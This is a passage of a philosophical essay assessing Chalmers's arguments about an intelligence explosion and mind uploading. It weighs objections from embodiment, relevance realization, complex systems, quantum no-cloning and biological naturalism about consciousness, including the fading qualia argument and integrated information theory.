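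Chalmers reads Greenfield as saying that AI might leave out understanding, Heylighen embodiment, and Nunn culture. He answers Greenfield by swapping one word for another, but this won't work against the other two, because a body and a culture are supposed to be conditions of intelligence, not other names for it. Nunn's concern about culture is plausible. A gifted child who grew up alone would be unlikely to invent algebra, and working mathematicians rely on inherited notation and on colleagues who catch their mistakes.

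Chalmers answers that if bodies and cultures are crucial, engineers can supply them. They could give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent systems, or extend an emulation beyond the brain to include simulated physical and cultural surroundings. He admits that this may take more resources than simulating a brain alone. This reply defeats Heylighen's second premise, since the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require the AI to be a closed system.

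Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values might hold machines back, so that their growth would level off instead of exploding. Chalmers finds the point intriguing but notes that Heylighen's only reason for it is that values require a rich environment, so an AI that had such an environment would not face the problem. That seems right as far as it goes, though someone who doubts that a machine can value anything will still doubt it when the machine has a rich environment.

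### The cost of a body and the pace of the world

Unlike a robot's surroundings, a simulated world can run faster than real time, but programmers have to write it. They can already simulate walking on firm ground quite well. Mud, cloth and cooking are harder to simulate, and other people are hardest. If an AI has to learn from conversation, its simulated neighbours must converse about as well as people do, so the programmers would need human-level AI before they could use the simulation to produce it.

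Brain emulation offers a way round this, because engineers who could emulate one person could emulate a village of a hundred with about a hundred times the computing power. If computing power for a given price doubled every two years, the village would become affordable about thirteen years after the individual, a short delay compared with the century that Chalmers allows for embodiment and surroundings.

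An AI can also learn from a simulation only what follows from the rules its programmers wrote. It could practise surgery in a simulated hospital, but it would not discover a side effect that nobody had put into the simulated patients. A simulation that worked upwards from atoms might reveal the side effect, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. So AIs will often have to experiment in the real world to gain new knowledge of medicine or materials.

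Experience in the physical world can't be sped up. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations. If every generation needed a twenty-year childhood, this would take 980 years. If each needed only one year of physical experience, it would take 49 years, which still fits Chalmers's "within decades". The timescale therefore depends on how much new experience each generation needs, which the embodiment critics have not estimated.

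There are reasons to expect the amount to be small. A program can pass on what it has learned by copying, whereas parents have to teach each child to tie its shoes. Robots can also learn in parallel and pool their experience, so a thousand of them would gather about nineteen years' worth in a week. This would help them learn to pick up many kinds of cup, but not find out whether a new paint lasts ten years outdoors.

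Talking with humans would also be slow for a mind running a thousand times as fast as ours, since a ten-minute conversation would seem to last a week. Machines could avoid the wait by talking mainly to one another, and might then develop a culture that changed at their own speed. A critic who thinks intelligence depends on culture could reply that such a culture might lose touch with anything worth knowing. That objection concerns where an intelligence explosion would lead, and gives no reason to think one couldn't happen.

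### Intelligent behaviour without a body

In 2012 nobody could test the embodiment objection against a capable system without a body. Today's language models are such systems. They learn mostly from text, with further training on tasks such as programming, and most never control a body.

Some AI systems now do mathematics at a very high level. The best score on the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original problems, was about 5% in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the one problem still unsolved by any AI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer distinguish better systems from worse ones. The systems can also keep working for a long time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier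 AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a system needs a body of its own to behave intelligently, but they don't refute it for every kind of behaviour. Mathematics and programming are among the kinds of intellectual work furthest from bodily skill, and a system that can prove theorems may be unable to repair a boiler.

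Defenders of embodiment can also point out that people with bodies wrote the text the models were trained on. For example, a model's output may call one argument "weightier" than another, a comparison that only creatures who lift things would have invented. So the models' intelligence may come from embodied people. This is a fair point, but Chalmers's argument doesn't require machines to become intelligent independently of people. The models' development fits Nunn's view rather well, since they became capable by absorbing an enormous written culture.

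Machines' borrowing from human writing would matter if it meant they could only recombine what people had already written. This seems unlikely in mathematics, because a program can check whether a machine's new proof is correct. In chemistry, a machine would need a laboratory to test its ideas.

None of these results show that the systems want anything, and some writers think wanting was always the central issue in embodiment. *Glamour muscles* (2023) argues that having a body, or moving it through space, is a trivial kind of embodiment, and that the important kind is the continual work of keeping the body intact and revising how it functions. On this view, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a walking robot, and the robot body Chalmers offers would not by itself provide the kind of embodiment that matters.

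### Organisms that make themselves

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) build on this idea to argue that only living things are agents. An agent, in their sense, acts for its own reasons, in pursuit of its own goals.

One argument that intelligence and agency depend on a living body begins with how a cell stays alive. Enzymes speed up the reactions that make the cell's large molecules, including more enzymes. Those reactions work only in the right mixture of chemicals, which a membrane maintains by controlling what enters and leaves. The cell makes the membrane too. Every working part therefore depends on other parts to produce it and helps to produce others. Biologists call this self-production autopoiesis. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while by melting and drawing up wax, but it doesn't make the wick.

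Jaeger and colleagues derive goals from this:

1. An organism exists only as long as its own activity keeps rebuilding it.
2. So some outcomes are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever anyone else wants.
3. A machine does not produce itself, and its tasks come from outside.
4. So organisms have goals of their own, while machines have only the goals that people give them.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison has goals in this sense, although it isn't aware of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has no such goals, because it does nothing to make its battery or motor, and its return serves an engineer's goal of cleaning floors.

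Jaeger and colleagues add that motivation ultimately comes from being fragile and mortal. That may explain how goals arose, but it explains many human goals poorly. A hunger striker, for example, cares more about her cause than about staying alive. They can reply that complex animals build new goals on top of the basic goal of survival. But if those new goals can work against survival, it is less clear why a system must have had to survive in order to have goals.

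Premise 3 also relies on a contrast between inner and outer sources that is hard to apply. The bacterium's attraction to sugar came from natural selection, which is also outside the individual bacterium. Jaeger and colleagues can say that the attraction still belongs to the bacterium because its continued existence depends on it. A language model's existence can depend on its performance too, since companies withdraw models that do badly. But the bacterium keeps itself alive, while the model relies on people to keep it running.

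That difference is real, and the results of 2026 don't change it. GPT-6 Astra solves problems that people set, on computers that people maintain. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require machines with goals of their own. If people told a machine to design a better successor, and told the successor to do the same, the process could continue without any machine having goals of its own. Such machines might even be less likely to stop, because they wouldn't lose interest in the work.

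Uploading is more vulnerable to this argument. An uploaded person's hardware would depend on technicians and a power station. Her emulation might include simulated cells that made simulated enzymes, but those cells could not repair the computer if the emulation crashed. On Jaeger and colleagues' view, she would no longer be an agent, however well the program imitated one. Her friends might find this hard to believe if she still argued with them about politics and kept her promises.

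### Judging what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues' second argument concerns what algorithms can do, so it bears more directly on the intelligence explosion. They distinguish small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a chess game, someone has specified the possible positions, the legal moves and the goal. In a large world, nobody has specified these things, and anyone trying to solve a problem must first decide what the problem is.

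Suppose a waiter hears a crash. The broken glass matters, and so does the child walking barefoot towards it. The colour of the curtains doesn't matter, unless the crash came from the curtain rail. Jaeger and colleagues call the ability to pick out what matters "relevance realization", and argue:

1. An agent in a large world must judge what is relevant before it can apply any rule for solving problems.
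2. An algorithm works only inside a frame that someone has specified in advance.
3. An algorithm that chose the frame would need a frame of its own, which another algorithm would have to choose, and so on without end.
4. So no algorithm can fully capture the judgement of relevance.
5. Organisms make such judgements all the time.
6. So what organisms do is not, at bottom, computation.

They support this by arguing that nobody could list everything that might be relevant in a large world, and that relevant things share no property by which a program could recognize them.

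The regress in premise 3 can stop, as Jaeger and colleagues' own example of a bacterium shows. The bacterium swims towards sugar without first choosing a frame, because it inherits a habit that served its ancestors and was shaped by many generations of trial and error. If evolution can end the regress by giving an organism tendencies that work well enough, training might do the same for a machine. Jaeger and colleagues would object that programmers still specify the machine's frame and its target. But that objection is about where the goals come from, and the regress adds nothing to it.

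Premise 2 is ambiguous about whether a frame fixes only a program's basic symbols and operations or also what the program can notice. People can write about black holes in English without adding to its 26 letters. Similarly, a language model's fixed set of symbols doesn't limit it to a fixed set of topics. That programmers settled a program's basic operations in advance doesn't show that they also settled what it can notice.

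Jaeger and colleagues also grant that an algorithm can mimic relevance realization. They conclude only that it can never capture the whole process, and they compare this with Gödel's proof that formal systems are incomplete. People don't capture everything either. When Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked viewers in a 1999 experiment to count the passes between basketball players, about half failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. A machine could be far better than people at judging relevance and still not capture the whole process.

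The 2026 results also bear on this question, but they are less decisive than they look. A task that takes a programmer 16 hours involves choosing which files to open and which error messages to ignore, so a system that completes it must be doing something that works like judging relevance. However, someone had already defined each task and decided what counted as success, and a FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, so these were large problems in fairly restricted settings. A harder test would be to give a system a laboratory and a budget and see whether it found questions that scientists thought worth asking.

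If a machine passed the test, Jaeger and colleagues could call that mimicry too. But if every success counts as mimicry, their claim makes no prediction about what machines will do. It therefore does not rule out machine intelligence as Chalmers defined it, in terms of what machines do.

Jaeger and colleagues' account is also hard to reconcile with physics. They say that it requires no new forces or laws, but also that it refutes the thesis that every physical process is computable, because the possible futures of living things don't form a set that anyone could specify beforehand. But a simulation doesn't need a list of possible outcomes. For example, a program can simulate water molecules without a list of the shapes a snowflake can take. If the known laws are computable and organisms obey them, a detailed enough simulation should behave as organisms do, including when they do something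 new. Jaeger and colleagues reasonably warn against confusing such a simulation with the process it describes, but this warning doesn't limit how the simulation can behave.

They draw further support from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no algorithmic model can completely capture a system whose processes all produce one another. Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart challenged him in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009). They expressed this circular production in the lambda calculus, a standard mathematical language for describing programs, and concluded that a computer could in principle simulate it. They left open whether living things have other features that might resist computation. Mossio does not oppose the biological approach, and Jaeger and colleagues rely on his work for their own account of how organisms maintain themselves.

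They call a related difficulty the "starting problem". If each part of a cell needs the others to exist, none of them could come first. Living cells avoid this problem by coming from earlier cells, and a programmer could likewise start the simulation with all the parts in place.

### Complex systems and prediction

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), but they argue from mathematics. Their main argument is:

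1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets a computer reproduce what it does.
3. A computer can run only what someone can express mathematically.
4. So no computer will ever equal human intelligence.

In a complex system of this kind, the parts affect one another in ways that keep changing, so a model that fits past behaviour may fail later. For example, an economic model built on ten years of prices can become useless when a new technology changes what people buy.

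Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion follows only if a machine has to model human beings to become intelligent. They could reply that engineers have no other example of general intelligence to work from. But engineers don't have to copy the example. Chess programs, for instance, play better than grandmasters without modelling how a grandmaster's brain works.

Premise 2 also doesn't distinguish between predicting exactly what a system will do and producing behavior typical of it. No weather program can predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next year, but a good one can produce a year of weather typical of Leeds. An AI has to act intelligently, which doesn't require predicting what any particular person would do. Even an upload would only have to behave within the person's normal range of variation.

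Landgrebe and Smith also concluded that machines would not master human language. Their book came out a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Language models now hold long conversations about subjects their programmers never considered, which is strong evidence against the prediction. One can still argue that fluent conversation is not mastery, but it is now hard to name a conversational test that most people pass and the best models fail.

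### Minds that cannot be copied

Most of these objections concern what any machine could do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asks instead whether anyone could copy a particular brain, or predict what it will do, without destroying it, which he regards as an unsolved scientific question. On matters of principle, he thinks believers in the singularity are the conservatives, because they take ordinary views about physics and the brain to their logical conclusion. He thinks people who call uploading a fantasy should be able to say what in physics rules it out.

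He cares about the answer because copying would make it hard to know what to expect. In a puzzle he adapts from Bostrom, you lie unconscious in a white room while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes you, but if it lands heads, she makes a thousand copies of you and wakes each in its own white room. When you wake in a white room, how likely is it that the coin landed heads? Many people say one half, since the coin was fair.

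Now suppose that on heads only one of the thousand rooms is white and the rest are blue. You again wake in a white room. If you would have said one half before seeing the colour, you should now lower the probability of heads to 1/1001, because heads gave you one chance in a thousand of seeing white, while tails made white certain. To get one half here, you would have to start out thinking heads a thousand times as likely as tails, and then your answer to the original puzzle would have to be 1000/1001. Each approach gives a strange answer to one of the puzzles. Aaronson adds that such puzzles are no evidence that minds can't be copied, since copying could be possible even if it raises philosophical problems.

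Physics does forbid some copying. A qubit, the smallest unit of quantum information, can be in a state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are numbers that determine how likely a measurement is to give 0 or 1. Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that what happens to |0⟩ and |1⟩ separately determines what happens to a combination of them. So the machine would have to turn the combined state into

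α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

But two separate copies of the original would be

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

The two expressions differ unless α or β is zero, so no such machine is possible. This is the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the qubit doesn't help, because a measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information.

The theorem would rule out copying minds only if unknown quantum states affected what people do. Aaronson doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, and he rejects the idea that quantum randomness makes anyone free. A robot that took its random numbers from decaying atoms would be no freer than one that got them from an ordinary program. He is interested in what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where there is no agreed way to assign probabilities. Whether we will meet aliens within 500 years is uncertain in this way, unlike the result of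 a coin toss.

He suggests that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", may carry Knightian uncertainty left over from the beginning of the universe. A photon carrying one might reach a brain and disturb a few molecules beside an ion channel. The channel could then open and make a neuron fire when it otherwise wouldn't have, which eventually changes the person's decision. Nobody could have calculated even the probability of that decision, because nobody could have learned the photon's state without disturbing it.

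A photon from an ordinary laser would not qualify, because an observer could examine the laser and work out what kind of photons it emits. The qubit has to come from the early universe without passing through anything an observer could measure in this way. Aaronson considers the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe, but finds two problems. The radiation dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so the qubits would have had to survive until then. And someone deep in a mine, where the radiation can't reach, would apparently lose her freedom until she came back up. He claims only that the freebit picture is coherent and that evidence could refute it, not that it is true.

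Even if it is true, it does not rule out an intelligence explosion. Aaronson distinguishes simulating a particular brain from simulating something brain-like that can pass for a person, and only the particular brain would be impossible to copy. An upload might also survive the loss of its freebits if engineers replaced them with random numbers. The person's family would notice no difference as long as the upload's choices stayed within the range of what the person might have done.

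She would lose a kind of freedom and individuality. Aaronson thinks that a person has no free will if an outside observer can predict that person's choices, or even their exact probabilities. Many philosophers disagree, holding that people are free when they act on their own reasons. They would add that a stray photon from the early universe doesn't make a decision any more one's own. Aaronson leaves aside what makes a choice one's own, and claims only that unpredictability is necessary for free will.

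The point about individuality doesn't depend on free will. If nobody can copy a living brain, destroying it is a permanent loss, whereas the owner of an emulation can keep backups. Aaronson thinks deleting one copy of an emulated person might be no worse than damaging property if other copies remain, but that society should treat deleting the last one as murder. His reason is that this destroys a unique store of knowledge and experience, so nobody needs to know whether emulations are conscious to apply the rule. By the same reasoning, deleting a copy that had lived for a year since its last backup would destroy a year of unique experience.

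Quantum physics allows one kind of transfer, called quantum teleportation. A sender and receiver share pairs of linked particles in advance. The sender measures a qubit together with her half of a pair and transmits the result, which the receiver uses to recreate the qubit's original state. The measurement unavoidably destroys the original, so there is never a second copy. If freebits mattered, a person might in principle move this way to another body that could hold quantum states, but she could not keep her freebits if she became a file on an ordinary computer.

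## Whether an uploaded mind would be conscious

Even if an upload returned to the original person's job, laughed at the same jokes and said she felt fine, it would still be unclear whether she felt anything. Philosophers, following Thomas Nagel, call a system conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, but not a stone. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for a being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences.

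Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that people need to consider whether an upload would be conscious before they upload. If all that remains of someone is a zombie, which might behave just as she did but isn't conscious, then arguably she no longer exists. If she does exist in some sense, her life has lost much of its meaning and value.

The intelligence explosion depends only on what machines do, so it could happen even if none of them were conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), doubts that ordinary computers can be conscious, but he thinks that an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may count as actual intelligence. He also says that some forms of intelligence may need living tissue, which would be a problem for the explosion regardless of one's view of consciousness.

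Theorists disagree about what a system needs to be conscious. On a functionalist theory, consciousness depends on causal organization, so a silicon system could be conscious if its parts affected one another in the right way. On a biological theory, only living or biological systems can be conscious. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He says that nobody knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but nobody knows how neurons do it either, and that without a principled difference between them we should assume that both can. The cases differ somewhat, though, because each of us knows from experience that at least one brain is conscious, and nobody knows this about a chip.

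Many AI researchers seem to expect conscious machines. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, in which 25% expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% by 2100. But these researchers are experts on what machines can do, and the dispute is about whether machines would be conscious.

### Searle's room and Block's crowd

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself alone in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he finds the matching shapes in the rulebook and passes out the shapes it prescribes. The shapes form sensible answers, so the people outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but Searle still understands none of it. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs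 a program, he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders can say that his head would then contain two minds, each unaware of the other's thoughts, and that one of them would understand Chinese. This is hard to believe, but Searle's sincere report that he doesn't understand Chinese cannot refute it, because the report comes from the English-speaking mind.

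Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to an upload. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He thought it obvious that the man and the pipes would not understand Chinese, either separately or together. But it isn't obvious from looking at a Chinese speaker's brain that it understands Chinese either, and we know that it does.

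Searle's best-known comparison is between simulating a brain and simulating a rainstorm. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated brain to produce a mind. He believed that brains cause consciousness through their particular biological powers, much as stomachs digest food.

Block described a machine that converses perfectly but has no intelligence. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and produces the next line. If there were 1,000 sensible things to say at each of 20 turns, the list would have 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth, so nobody could build the machine. The example still makes it hard to argue that the right behaviour is enough for a mind. It doesn't count against uploading, because a functional isomorph has to match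 the brain's internal causal structure as well as its behaviour, and a lookup table doesn't.

Block's earlier example, from 1978, does match a person's internal organization. He imagined a billion people, roughly the population of China at the time, using two-way radios to play the parts of a person's internal states for an hour and together controlling an artificial body. If organization is sufficient for consciousness, the crowd as a whole might feel a toothache that no one in it feels. Block thought this was absurd, or at least that it put the burden of proof on functionalists. Chalmers tries to meet that burden with his argument about gradual replacement.

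### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The argument asks what would happen to a person's consciousness during gradual uploading:

1. Engineers replace her neurons one by one with devices that have exactly the same inputs, outputs and effects on their neighbours.
2. Her behaviour, including what she says about her experiences, is therefore the same as it would have been without the replacements.
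3. Her consciousness must disappear suddenly, fade gradually or stay throughout.
4. It is implausible that it would disappear suddenly.
5. It is implausible that it would fade.
6. So it stays, and the system with no neurons left is conscious.

If consciousness disappeared suddenly, a person with, say, 40% of her neurons replaced would have rich experiences, and one more replacement would leave her with none. Chalmers responds by dividing that replacement into ten or more smaller ones. Her consciousness then either fades over these smaller steps or vanishes at one of them, which he can divide further. A defender of sudden disappearance eventually has to say that replacing one tiny component ended her consciousness.

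If consciousness fades, there must be stages when the person is still conscious but her experience is much poorer than before. In Chalmers's 1996 example, Dave is watching a noisy basketball game. Joe's brain is organized the same way as Dave's, but half of its neurons have been replaced with silicon. Joe sees pale pink where Dave sees bright red, and hears a distant rumble where Dave hears the crowd roar. Yet Joe says that the uniforms are dazzling and the noise is deafening, and seems to believe it. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a rational person whose mind was working normally could be so wrong about his own experience.

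He also predicts that partial uploading would persuade most people that uploads can be conscious, because few would seriously suspect friends and relatives who had silicon parts and behaved normally of being zombies. He is probably right, but the friends and relatives would behave just as normally if they had lost all experience, so people's confidence would not be good evidence that they were conscious.

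In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers applied a similar argument to the Chinese Room. Suppose tiny demons replace the neurons in a Chinese speaker's head, each doing the work of one neuron. Fewer and fewer demons then share the work, recording the neurons' states on slips of paper, until one demon does all of it. The resulting system is much like Searle's room. If consciousness survived each change, this system is conscious too. The demon need not understand Chinese, any more than a single neuron does, because the organization lies in how the slips affect one another through the demon's work.

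### Whether exact replacements are possible

Several critics reject Chalmers's assumption that functional isomorphs are possible, because they think a silicon neuron could never do exactly what a living one does. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argues that a part-silicon brain would work differently inside and eventually behave differently, because neural activity also depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields and very precise timing.

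Rosa Cao, another philosopher, gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes, so a device that replaced a neuron would have to detect the gas at an enormous number of places. Seth cites a finding that neurons may fire some of their spikes to protect themselves from a build-up of damaging chemicals. A silicon device would have no such chemicals, but it would have to fire as if it did to match the neuron's output.

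If these critics are right, behaviour might change during the replacement, and the person might notice that something was wrong. Premise 2 would then be false, and the question of whether she could lose her experience without noticing would not arise.

A defender could include the chemistry in the simulation, as Chalmers proposed in reply to Greenfield. A computer would then calculate how the gas spread and the waste built up, and signal to the devices accordingly. This would in one way be easier for an upload with no neurons left, because its simulated neurons would not need to exchange real chemicals with living ones. But Chalmers's route to the full upload includes brains that are part living and part simulated, and these would still need that exchange.

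The argument also doesn't require a practical way of making the devices, because its conclusion is conditional. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that even if functional isomorphs made of silicon are impossible, it could still be true that any such isomorph would be conscious. Seth is unimpressed by this kind of defence because he thinks we learn little about our own world by imagining a situation that its laws may rule out. His objection seems too strong if the only obstacle is the number of sensors, but fair if nothing except a neuron could do a neuron's job, in which case the conditional would be of no use to anyone hoping to upload.

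### Whether someone could miss the loss of her own experience

Other critics grant the exact replacements and deny premise 5. According to Seth, Block objects that the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on biological material, replacing the material will change the person's experience, but she will go on saying that nothing has changed because her organization stays the same. A biological theorist should expect this result, so it is not an objection to the theory.

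People sometimes make large mistakes about their own experience. Patients with Anton's syndrome, who have usually lost their sight through damage to the visual parts of the brain, insist that they can see. They also walk into furniture and invent descriptions of the room, so other people can tell that something is wrong. Joe, by contrast, would catch every ball, and Chalmers regards this difference as important because Joe's mental processes work as well as Dave's.

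In 2023 Block replied that Joe's processes are not working well, because introspection should give people accurate beliefs about what their experience is like, and Joe's beliefs about his are completely wrong. Chalmers says that Joe is not malfunctioning because he is functionally identical to Dave, but this assumes that only functional organization can determine whether something is malfunctioning. Mogensen thinks Block is right to object, though he still finds Joe's situation bizarre and would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

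Mogensen's own objection avoids Joe's error altogether by appealing to vagueness. Suppose a builder replaces the planks of a wooden boat with steel, one at a time. No single plank turns it from a wooden boat into something else, and for a while there is no definite answer to whether it is still a wooden boat. Its shape, meanwhile, stays the same. Mogensen suggests that consciousness could depend on neurons as being a wooden boat depends on wood:

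- Dave's experience of the game is one particular pattern of activity across his whole brain.
- The pattern stays the same as silicon replaces neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity.
- So halfway along, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Dave's vivid experience, and definite that he has no other.
- Near the end, he definitely has no experience at all.

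Joe never mistakes a dim experience for a vivid one, because he never has a dim experience. No single replacement switches off his consciousness either, because none takes him directly from definitely having the experience to definitely not having it.

The proposal works only if an experience belongs to a pattern across the whole brain. If seeing depended on one region and hearing on another, engineers could replace the visual region and leave Joe definitely hearing the crowd but wrongly believing he also saw it. Mogensen cites evidence that conscious experience involves coordinated activity across much of the brain, but acknowledges that other researchers dispute this.

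If a surgeon were about to operate on Joe without an anaesthetic, Mogensen's proposal might imply that there is no fact about whether it would hurt. Many people would find this hard to accept, because they feel that even the faintest pain is either there or not. But Chalmers's argument depends on showing that every alternative is implausible, and vague consciousness is not clearly harder to believe in than the view that a billion people linked by radio could together feel a single toothache.

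### What a simulation preserves

Chalmers argues not only that a functional isomorph would be conscious, but also that it would have the same kinds of experience as the original. In his dancing qualia argument, someone has both her own neural circuit for colour and a silicon duplicate, with a switch between them. If the duplicate produced blue experiences where the original produced red ones, flipping the switch back and forth would make a ripe tomato alternate between looking red and looking blue to her. Her functional organization would stay the same, so she would not notice. Chalmers finds this too strange to accept. Mogensen reports that Chalmers once thought this argument stronger than the fading qualia argument but now prefers the fading one.

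He concludes that consciousness is an organizational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causal organization have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. This gives him an answer to Searle's storm example. A simulated storm isn't wet because wetness depends on water, but a simulated computer really is a computer because being a computer is an organizational invariant. The blog post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the example of a calculator, which really does add and multiply when simulated.

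These examples leave open whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition. Seth accepts that simulating a computation carries it out, and says the dispute is over whether consciousness is a computation. Chalmers uses his replacement arguments to class consciousness with being a computer, as a property that a simulation can also have, so his answer to Searle depends on those arguments.

Seth argues that it is circular to object that a simulated storm would feel wet to a simulated person caught in it, because the objection assumes that simulated people feel things.

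### Integrated information

According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, silicon can be conscious, as Chalmers holds, but an ordinary computer running a brain emulation would not be. The theory equates a system's consciousness with how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). Φ depends on the physical layout of causes and effects in the hardware, regardless of what the program simulates.

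A brain's neurons influence one another directly and all at once. An ordinary computer simulating them fetches the numbers for a few neurons, updates them and stores the results before moving on to the next few. Graham Findlay, Tononi and their colleagues analysed a small computer that perfectly reproduced the behaviour of an even smaller network of switches. According to integrated information theory, the network formed one integrated whole, but the computer broke up into many small units with very little Φ, and would have done so whatever network it simulated.

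The theory therefore has different implications for two kinds of gradual uploading. If engineers replaced each neuron with a separate chip, connected to its neighbours just as the neuron was, the person could remain conscious. If they instead moved the same processing by radio to an ordinary computer, as Chalmers also allows, her consciousness would break up, because the computer would lack the causal organization that matters. The theory also implies that premise 4 or premise 5 is false, since she would lose her experience while sincerely saying that she hadn't.

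Chalmers can reply that the emulation's organization is physically present in the computer, because the state of one part of the computer's memory causes changes in another part through the processor. The two sides disagree about whether such indirect causation is enough.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and his colleagues argued that experiments cannot support integrated information theory. In principle, a network without feedback loops can reproduce the outputs of any network with them over a fixed period. The theory assigns zero Φ to the loop-free network, so the two would differ in consciousness but answer every question identically. Defenders reply that the theory starts from features of experience itself and doesn't depend only on what subjects report. Functionalism also faces this difficulty, because a behavioural test could not distinguish a conscious functional duplicate from an unconscious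 one.

### Consciousness as a further fact

Chalmers holds that consciousness is a further fact, meaning that someone could know everything about a system's physical structure and still not know what its experiences are like. He cites Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who lives in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but doesn't know what it is like to see red.

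Dennett found it puzzling that someone could believe this and also be so friendly to functionalism. He read Chalmers's 2010 article as a mystery story that seems to be about the singularity but is really about consciousness. Chalmers replied that consciousness plays a marginal role in the article, and that his two views answer different questions. One is whether consciousness goes with biological material or with functional organization, and the other is how consciousness is related to whichever it goes with.

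Chalmers thinks that a law of nature links consciousness to a system's organization, whatever the system is made of, though we cannot deduce this law from the physical facts alone. Similarly, Newton could say that gravity depends on an object's mass, whatever the object is made of, without being able to explain why masses attract.

Dennett liked the fading and dancing arguments and wondered why they hadn't persuaded Chalmers to accept type-A materialism, the view that there is no gap between knowing the physical facts and knowing the facts about consciousness. Chalmers replied that the situations in those arguments are strange but logically possible. Even if they were impossible, the arguments would show only that if either a brain or its silicon isomorph is conscious, the other is too. If there is a gap between neurons and experience, there is an equally large one between silicon and experience.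 He concluded that the arguments lead to type-A materialism only if one already assumes it.

This is a good defence of Chalmers's consistency, and he notes that Kurzweil holds the same combination of views. But if the physical facts don't settle which systems are conscious, a law linking consciousness to living neurons would be just as coherent as one linking it to organization. Chalmers has to choose between them by asking which has the more plausible consequences, and people have had no practice judging what is plausible in a half-silicon brain.

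The philosopher Richard Brown used simulated worlds to raise another problem. Philosophers usually take the possibility of zombies to count against materialism, because a zombie in their strictest sense is a physical duplicate of a conscious person. Brown argued that a materialist could allow for zombies:

1. Suppose that consciousness is a biological property, as some materialists believe.
2. Then a perfect simulation of a conscious person is not conscious.
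3. If the simulation includes a perfect copy of our physics, the simulated person is a physical duplicate of the original.
4. So there could be a physical duplicate without consciousness, even though materialism is true.

Chalmers rejects line 3 because the original person's brain consists of neurons, while the simulated one consists of states of a silicon computer, so the simulated person is only a functional duplicate. To people inside the simulation, their brains would seem to have the same physical structure as ours, but the structures would still differ. Chalmers compares the case to a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, so it isn't water even if the inhabitants call it that.

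He adds that if the simulated person lacked consciousness, the difference would have to come from whatever underlies the physical processes, since the pattern of causes and effects would be the same. That brings Brown's biological view close to Russellian monism, the theory that physics describes what matter does but not what it is in itself, and that this inner nature explains consciousness.

According to Chalmers's reply, a thorough materialist can still think that an upload would be a zombie, so doubts about uploading do not depend on souls or anything else outside the physical world.

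### Life and the parts of a neuron

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He objects to the replacement argument mainly by rejecting its assumption that exact silicon equivalents are possible, and he also endorses Block's objection to premise 5. He says his arguments give reasons to doubt that machines could be conscious but do not prove that conscious machines are impossible.

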